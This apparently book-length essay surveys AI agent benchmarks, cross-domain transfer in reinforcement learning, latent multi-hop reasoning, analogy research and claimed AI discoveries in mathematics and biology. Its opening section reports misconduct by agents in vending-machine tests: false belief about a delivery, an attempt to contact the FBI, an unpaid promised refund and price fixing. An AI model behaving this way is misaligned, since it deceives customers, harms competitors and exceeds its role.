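Some open-ended goals outside research do have a numerical score, but it comes late and doesn't show which decision was wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee without human help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. In its worst run, which ended at $476, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI.

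A model can also reach a high balance while behaving badly. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made about $8,000 on average in a harder version of the test, a record at the time. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged to fix prices. The score measured profit, not whether the model met conditions that an honest shopkeeper takes for granted.

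Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job in a real office in Project Vend (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced the end of the discount, but was offering it again within days.

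Newer Claude models mostly made a profit in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The company gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. In effect, people had noticed where the agent's judgement failed and added a check there.

AI Village, a project run by the non-profit AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a goal that they pursue in public. In its first experiment, in April 2025, four agents were asked to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month, while visitors to the website offered advice. The next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer helped host the event. During the preparations, the agents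 wasted hours on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Some people presumably donated or attended because the organisers were AI agents, so these totals partly reflect novelty. Kirgis and colleagues mention that poor choice of data was again a main failure in a later AI Village experiment on training a model.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) has a larger sample and stricter judges. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product designs, video animations and small games. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent received the client's brief and files and worked without help. People then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of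 the projects, and GPT-5 did so for 1.7%.

GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 214 minutes. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, GPT-5 would have about an 11% chance of completing an 11.5-hour project, which is several times its actual score on the freelance jobs. Messy goals and demanding clients may explain some of the shortfall. The subject matter may also contribute, because METR tests mostly software, while many of the freelance jobs required the agent to judge drawings, sound or video. Agents have improved a great deal since these first results, so the results are better evidence of the gap between the two kinds of test than of what a current agent could earn.

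## Whether skill in one domain carries over to another

GPT-5's trouble with the freelance jobs raises the question whether skill at writing software helps with drawings or video. A model can be good at both simply because its developers trained it on both, so high scores in many fields aren't evidence that skill in one carries over to another.

Suppose a developer trains a model on both electricity contracts and heating systems, and it scores 80% in each. To find out whether skill carried over from contracts to heating, the developer could take a copy of the model from before this training, train it on contracts alone, and test it on heating before and after. If the heating score rises from 40% to 50%, training on contracts added ten points. If it stays at 40%, the first model's 80% in heating probably came from the heating examples.

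Researchers have run many experiments like this in which they hold a domain out of reinforcement learning only. The pre-training data usually includes a good deal about that domain, so the experiments can't show how the model would perform in a field that was absent from all its training data.

### How often people transfer what they learn

People are worse at transfer than one might expect. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave participants a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

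Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10% of people solved the medical puzzle without the story and 30% after reading it. With a hint to use the story, 75 to 92% solved it. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

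Most people could therefore apply the general's solution but didn't think to until someone pointed it out. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different domains and look different on the surface. The language models in the car-wash tests had a similar weakness, since they had learned that a car wash needs a car but didn't use that fact.

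It can also be hard to tell where an idea came from. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants said he had thought of an advertisement about repairing light bulbs, in which lasers from several angles fuse a broken filament without damaging the glass. He had also noticed the resemblance to the fortress story, and the researchers couldn't tell which had led him to the solution.

Psychologists disagree about how common transfer is. Detterman (1993) argued that people rarely apply what they learn to new situations, while others cited in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* hold that transfer is everywhere for those who know where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the disagreement to comparisons of "apples and oranges". They classify studies of *far transfer* (transfer to very different situations) along nine dimensions, such as how different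 the subject matter is and how much time has passed. In their view, there is substantial evidence for far transfer under some conditions, but nobody has tested many of the important ones, and a single overall figure would be misleading.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) prepared training problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six.

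Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the models had practised only in another domain, but scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly improved unless the models had practised those domains. Practice in other domains helped with the easier mathematics tests but much less with AIME, a hard competition for school students. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen so much mathematics, code and science in pre-training that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out their skill in those domains. The other three domains were less familiar, so the models had to learn them.

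In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B and 5,000 problems per domain. Their logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
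| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved the mathematics score almost as much as practice on mathematics did. These puzzles seem unlikely to teach as much mathematics as mathematics problems do. Yang and colleagues explain the result much as Cheng and colleagues do, saying that the model already had the ability from pre-training and the practice activated it.

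### How much of the gain is transfer

Some of these gains may come only from learning to finish an answer in the right form. The science test is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Before training, the model scored between 8% and 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the checking program could read. It scored 19.6% after practice on mathematics and 21.5% after practice on logic, both still below guessing. Only practice on puzzles (29.2%) and on science itself (36.9%) took the model above 25%.

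Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, which provides a way to check this. The *base* version had only been through pre-training, while Alibaba had also trained the *instruct* version to follow instructions. One of their tests used zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house".

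| Training | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| Code | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| Similar grid puzzles | 34.6% | 36.2% |

The simplest explanation for the base version's large gain from code practice is that it learned to answer in the form the test required, rather than transferring skill from code. The instruct version scored 31.5% without any of this practice, and code practice added less than a point.

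Losses can be misleading in the same way. After practice on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the research on subgoals, the base version's average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%, while the instruct version's fell by only about two points. Changing the layout of the prompt had an even larger effect, though it doesn't remove any of a model's knowledge. An instruct model that had practised knights and knaves scored 73.2% on a mathematics test with the layout from its training, and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one.

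The results of Cheng and colleagues may contain a similar artefact. Their best model scored 45.2% on zebra puzzles, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a rival model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 0.5%. The test gives partial credit, so a randomly filled grid should score above 0.5%. The rival probably couldn't produce the required format, in which case its score is a poor measure of its logical ability.

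In Qwen models, a higher mathematics score is particularly weak evidence of transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers raised these scores with random rewards, or even with rewards for wrong answers. A rise after practice on logic puzzles therefore doesn't show that the logic helped.

### Models that can already reason

Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with a model that already answers well. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 tests to compare 18 published models with the models their developers had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains each model was trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points in others. Accuracy outside the training domains fell for 12 of the 18 models.

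Individual models vary widely around these averages. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder is a family of models that learned mostly from problems they set themselves. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 30.1 points in its own domain and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25.0 points in its own domain and 24.3 elsewhere. Since two closely related models can differ this much, an average over 18 models is a poor basis for predicting how another will do.

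Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, training three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write out long reasoning. One copy trained on mathematics, another on code, and the third on questions that require knowledge of other subjects. None showed a significant overall improvement outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 overall on everything else. It improved at code but got worse in subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

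The third copy practised knowledge questions but got worse at them, while it improved significantly at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics improved because less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. But the model is based on a Qwen model, and mathematics scores rise easily in Qwen models, so the result may not need this explanation.

They conclude that poor transfer is inherent in this kind of training, but the transfer in their results would be better described as small and unreliable. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant.

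The different starting points explain only part of the disagreement between these studies. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) started from an instruct model, Qwen2.5-3B, and still found large effects. Their library generates unlimited problems and checks the answers. After practice on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and searching, the model's score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Practice on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, though it remained very poor at games.

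These problems all came from one library, and training also rewarded the model for presenting its answers properly, so some of the gain may again come from learning the format. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Llama, on the library's mathematics problems to see whether they would improve on tests from outside it. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each gained half a point.

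### Which domains help which

Transfer was lopsided in several of the experiments, with practice in one domain helping another much more than the reverse. The results conflict on which domains help others and which benefit. Yang and colleagues found mathematics the easiest domain to improve through practice in other domains, while *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found it the hardest. That paper compares the accuracy guaranteed by a statistical argument, not raw scores. By this measure, practice on mathematics helped every other domain, by up to 25.9 points, while practice on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered mathematics by 4.0.

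*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that transfer varies sharply with the domain a model practises. It therefore proposes estimating transfer during training by comparing how problems from each domain change the model's internal numbers. If two domains push those numbers in similar directions, practice on one is likely to help the other. The training program can then give more time to domains that help the rest.

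Training in one domain can also reduce skill in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 40.8% on science, slightly better than the 38.3% it reached with science alone. When they trained it on science first and then mathematics, it scored 25.4% on science, about what guessing would give. Training on harder problems can also improve results on one test and worsen them on another. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on ordinary mathematics and another on harder problems. The model trained on harder problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test (73.1% against 82.3%).

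Training on several domains together avoids much of this damage. In another comparison by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics, science and logic together averaged 71.9% across the three, compared with 69.3% when trained on them one after another in the best order and 56.3% in the worst. A model trained on a single domain can still do better in that domain. Li, Pan and colleagues' base model scored 62.0% on puzzles after training only on puzzles, but 49.7% after training on a mixture of puzzles, mathematics and code. Training on a mixture makes a model broadly competent whether or not skill in one domain carries over to another.

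A way of working is the most plausible thing to carry over from one domain to another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The trained model averaged 53.2% on three broader tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 44.7% for the ordinary model without the tool. Giving the ordinary model the tool without training lowered its average to 38.7%. So the model had to learn how to use Python, and what it learned from mathematics was useful in chemistry too. However, many questions in these tests involve calculation, so the domains are closer to mathematics than they may appear.

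The next table brings together some of the results.

| Source | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Mathematics | Code | −3.2 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Code | Mathematics | −3.3 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Puzzles | Mathematics | +7.0 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B instruct | Algorithms | Algebra | +29.1 |
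| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B instruct | Algebra | ARC (grid patterns) | −2.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | All other domains | −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B instruct | Mathematics | All other domains | +1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics with Python | Science and general knowledge | +8.5 |

For an agent with open-ended goals, the most relevant question is whether practice on problems with checkable answers also helps on problems without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training small Qwen3 and Llama models with a verifier and with a *reward model*, which is trained to score how good an answer is. Practice on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as practice on mathematics with a verifier. But with a verifier alone, performance on open-ended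 requests soon stopped improving.

All these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family, and nearly all the tests require a single answer. Transfer might be better in a frontier model, which has more knowledge, but the evidence on size is mixed. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domains they were trained on, without a matching gain in others.

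### One general factor

Outsiders don't control how frontier models are trained, so they can't repeat the experiment and can only look for patterns in the finished models' scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It used principal component analysis, which first finds the single number per model that best accounts for the differences between models' scores across many tests. That number accounted for much of the variation, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The next most important pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

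*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the detail by rating how much each test question demands on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon. Researchers can use the resulting profile to predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't attempted. For the school, a profile would be more useful than a single number because it could show that a model is good at reasoning about tariffs but has little knowledge of heating.

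Neither kind of analysis can show that transfer produced the pattern. Imagine three companies that each sell a product made of two separate models, one for mathematics and one for law, with a switch that sends each question to the right model. The companies have small, medium and large budgets, and their products score 30%, 50% and 70% in mathematics and 35%, 55% and 75% in law. The mathematics and law scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation in them. Yet if the third company had never trained its mathematics model, its law score would still be 75%.

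Real models use the same parameters for all subjects, so some transfer between subjects is likely. But models also differ in size, training data quality and age, and each of these can affect every score. A comparison that includes models from several years will show a strong general factor because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Experiments that hold out a domain can identify a cause, but only in small models.

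### Uneven performance

A strong general factor can also coexist with large gaps in ability. On ClockBench, a 2025 test of reading clocks with hands, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. Models have since improved, but Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best still read only about half correctly. Models of the same generation were winning medals in mathematics competitions. Telling the time takes very little reasoning once you know where the hands point, so the models probably struggle to see the hands accurately, which skill at mathematics doesn't help with.

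METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found gaps between domains, using other groups' benchmarks as well as its own. Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems, although they were growing at a similar pace. Transfer between domains could explain the similar growth, but so could companies putting more effort into every domain at once. The gap has probably changed since 2025, because developers have worked hard on computer use.

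The gap is wider still for physical work. The *AI Index Report 2026* says robots succeed at household tasks about 12% of the time. A language model can explain how to load a dishwasher, but a robot has to judge the weight of a wet plate and recover when it slips. Robots also have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text, and they have mechanical limits that more knowledge can't remove. An agent might work out the best heating schedule for every classroom in the school, but the caretaker would still have to free the stuck radiator valve.

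## Combining knowledge from several domains in one problem

A model that has learned about heating and about electricity contracts can still fail to use both in one answer. The smallest version of this problem has two facts. Suppose one document states that the choir rehearses in the school hall, and another that the hall is on heating circuit 3. To work out which circuit must stay on for the choir, an agent has to connect the choir to the hall and the hall to the circuit. Researchers call this *two-hop* reasoning. The hall is the *bridge*, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

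### Joining two facts

A model that writes out its reasoning can write down the bridge, the entity that links two facts, and then look up the second fact. Researchers test whether it can join the facts without this help by making it answer immediately. Real facts are a poor test, because a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon, since many texts mention her alongside the song.

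Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the combined question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers wrote 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the separate facts. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to connect the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 combined questions.

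The models did well on these problems when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned the separate facts.

The order in which a model looks up facts can't by itself explain why the models failed at nearly all the pairs. A model processes text through its layers in one direction, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to use the birthplace. But chance would put about half the pairs in the right order, and training the first facts into early layers and the second into later ones didn't help.

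The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also did better when the second fact was real. For example, Llama learned invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then had to answer questions such as who created her favourite language. Without writing out any steps, it was right about 20% of the time. It would have been right about 65% of the time if it had always combined the facts correctly, because it didn't know the rest of the real facts.

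Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge has to play two roles. From "Russ is married to Hay", a model learns to produce Hay as an output. To answer the combined question, it needs Hay as the input to another lookup, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. Writing "Hay" down solves this, because the model then reads the name like any other word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in which models join facts reliably when the second step stays within what they saw in training, but fail when it doesn't. The paper proposes running text through the same layers repeatedly, so that the output of one pass can be the input to the next.

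Even without writing anything down, some newer models do much better. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon).

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Squaring the two-hop scores gives 36% and 10%, which are close to the three-hop scores. This is roughly what we would expect if each join succeeded or failed independently. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always do better.

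How well models combine facts also depends on the kind of fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts they already knew in about 80% of cases when the item linking them was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

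An agent can usually write out its steps, so this weakness need not stop it from doing the school's energy plan. But a two-hop question also includes cues about what to look up. From "Which circuit heats the room where the choir rehearses?", the model can see that it needs to find the room and then the circuit. The head teacher's request includes no such cue to look up the supply contract.

### Tracing the bridge inside a model

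A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the bridge or a memorised shortcut. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, looked for the bridge inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. This network is built from *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something people can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features influenced which others.

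In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and inserted features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced this answer, so the Texas step must have affected the output. The graph also contained such a link, alongside the two-step route.

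The researchers also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The model had chosen a word that fitted both the sound and the sense, and that word then acted much like a subgoal as the model wrote the line.

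These examples are selected successes. The researchers said the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable network is also an approximation that misses part of the calculation, including how the model determines which earlier words to use.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for something more general than the route a model takes on one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that most processes in the brain work separately and that a thought becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to many of them at once. The researchers report a similar arrangement in the middle layers of Claude, made up of patterns that the model can put into words, which they call the *J-space*.

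Once the pattern for France is active in a model, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Linking facts from different domains requires this flexibility, because the result of one lookup has to serve as the starting point for another.

To test whether the J-space mattered, the researchers prevented Claude from using it. The model still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This fluency makes it less likely that the researchers had simply damaged the model.

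The experiment suggests that more complex reasoning depends on the J-space, but it does not show how well the model combines facts from distant fields, or whether it notices that they belong together. Anthropic was also studying its own model, though it invited outside commentary, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). These two neuroscientists helped develop global workspace theory. They discussed Anthropic's report with one of the researchers while it was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so their comments are informed but not entirely independent. Whether such a workspace would make Claude conscious is a separate question from whether it helps the model combine facts.

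### Analogy as a mapping of relations

An analogy can suggest which knowledge from another field might be useful. In the standard account, Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), people draw an analogy by matching the relations between things and ignoring what the things themselves are like. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the idea that a light body revolves around a heavier one that attracts it, but they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow and hot like the sun.

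The fortress story and the tumour puzzle match in the same way:

| Fortress story | Medical puzzle |
|---|---|
| The general's army | The rays |
| The fortress | The tumour |
| Mines that a large force would set off | Healthy tissue that strong rays would destroy |
| Small groups arrive by different roads | Weak rays arrive from different directions |

Gentner also proposed that people prefer a connected system of relations, especially causal ones, to a collection of separate matches. The general divides his army because a large force would set off the mines. Someone who carries over this cause can see why dividing the rays should work. Matching "many roads" to "many directions" would not explain that on its own.

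To use an analogy, a solver has to think of an earlier case, match its parts to the new problem, carry over a conclusion and check that it holds. Gick and Holyoak's participants mostly struggled with the first step. Tests of language models nearly always skip that step, because they supply both the earlier case and the new problem.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with university students on four kinds of problem: patterns in grids of digits, strings of letters, pairs of words, and short stories. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of them, though the students were better at matching stories. In a typical letter problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m".

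Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on having seen the alphabet so often. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order to people and models. If the new order begins d, k, a, t, m, and "d k a" becomes "d k t", then "k a t" should become "k a m". People remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. In a later study, they moved the empty cell in the digit grids, which also reduced the models' accuracy more than people's. In the story problems, the models' choices depended partly on the order of the answers.

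Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled problems also required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which they were known to do poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people. This is a reasonable defence, because a model can understand an analogy and still make a mistake in applying it. But Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so counting may not explain the whole drop.

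Reasoning models, which can write out their counting, have also had trouble with altered problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero et al., 2025) used puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern of items by choosing the missing one from eight options. The models received descriptions of the items instead of pictures. The altered puzzles were larger, used a wider range of values, and included irrelevant features and uncertainty about what each item looked like.

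| System | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| ARLC, a specialised program | 98.6% | 88.0% |

Guessing would score 12.5%. The specialised program's result shows that the altered puzzles were still solvable. However, the puzzles tested tolerance of noise as well as analogy, and both language models date from January 2025, so the models' scores are weak evidence about today's best models.

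These tests also stay close to one domain, matching letters with letters and shapes with shapes. They don't require the model to search everything it knows for a distant idea that might help, as a research problem can.

### Number theory in a geometry problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its internal models had solved the famous *unit distance problem* by using tools from another branch of mathematics. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, when he asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface.

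If n points are placed in a row with spacing 1, n − 1 pairs are at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n such pairs. Erdős found that shrinking the grid gives more. On a grid with spacing 1, the points (5, 0) and (3, 4) are both 5 units from (0, 0), and so are ten others. If the grid shrinks by a factor of 5, every point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about 6n pairs.

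Number theory offers a way to find distances with many such points. Each grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form with whole a and b are the *Gaussian integers*, and they split into factors much as ordinary whole numbers do. The square of a point's distance from the centre is

a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi)

so looking for points at the same distance becomes a matter of factoring. Take 65, which is 5 × 13. Among the Gaussian integers these split further:

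- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Choosing one factor from each line gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. The points (4, 7) and (8, −1) are both √65 from the centre. The other choices and rotations bring the total to 16 such points, so about 8n pairs are this distance apart. Multiplying 65 by another suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of points again.

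But every extra prime also makes the distance longer, and the grid must be large enough to contain it. Erdős's best arrangement has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

The model's proof keeps the link between distances and factoring but replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems. A member of these systems takes more than two whole numbers to specify, while a Gaussian integer takes two, but it is still a complex number, so it can be drawn as a point on the same flat surface. According to OpenAI, the richer symmetries of these systems create many more differences of length exactly 1.

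The proof needs infinitely many such systems, because the result has to hold for larger and larger numbers of points. It gets them from *class field towers*, in which each number system contains the one before. Golod and Shafarevich's theory shows that some of these towers never end. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew the theory well, but its use in answering a question about points on a flat surface came as a surprise.

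The result is that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder reports that he described the gain as about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Doubling n multiplies n^1.014 by about 2.02, while growth in proportion to n would give a factor of 2. The gain is small but, unlike Erdős's, it does not shrink as n grows. The full problem remains open, since the best upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

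Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues note in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced to earlier work by several groups. The model did not invent the proof's main tools, and Erdős had already connected the problem with number theory. The model's contribution was to find that much more advanced tools could use this connection, a possibility mathematicians had missed for nearly 80 years. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the proof had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry.

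The proof is strong evidence that a model can combine distant fields, because mathematicians could check it without knowing how the model found it. It is weak evidence of how often a model can do so, because OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and we can't work out a success rate from one success without the number of failures. The claim that the model had no special training for mathematics comes from OpenAI itself.

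### The disputed enzyme discovery

In biology, a similar claim led to a dispute over where the idea came from. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that AI agents had found an unusual group of genes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers have adapted for editing genes. It includes a row of repeated DNA sequences, and RNA copied from this row guides an enzyme to its target.

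*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 AI agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. The agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats near the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It recognised the resemblance to CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

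The work combined programming and genetics with an analogy to CRISPR. In Gentner's terms, the parts are arranged like those of CRISPR, but nobody yet knows whether they function the same way. Laboratory tests showed that the virus's repeats produce a series of short RNAs, which is consistent with the analogy but doesn't establish what the RNAs do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed to be the first to recognise the repeats and a further protein as parts of the system.

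Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He had used Claude for much of that work, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, using data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later analysed too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed he had discussed these systems with Mestre for years.

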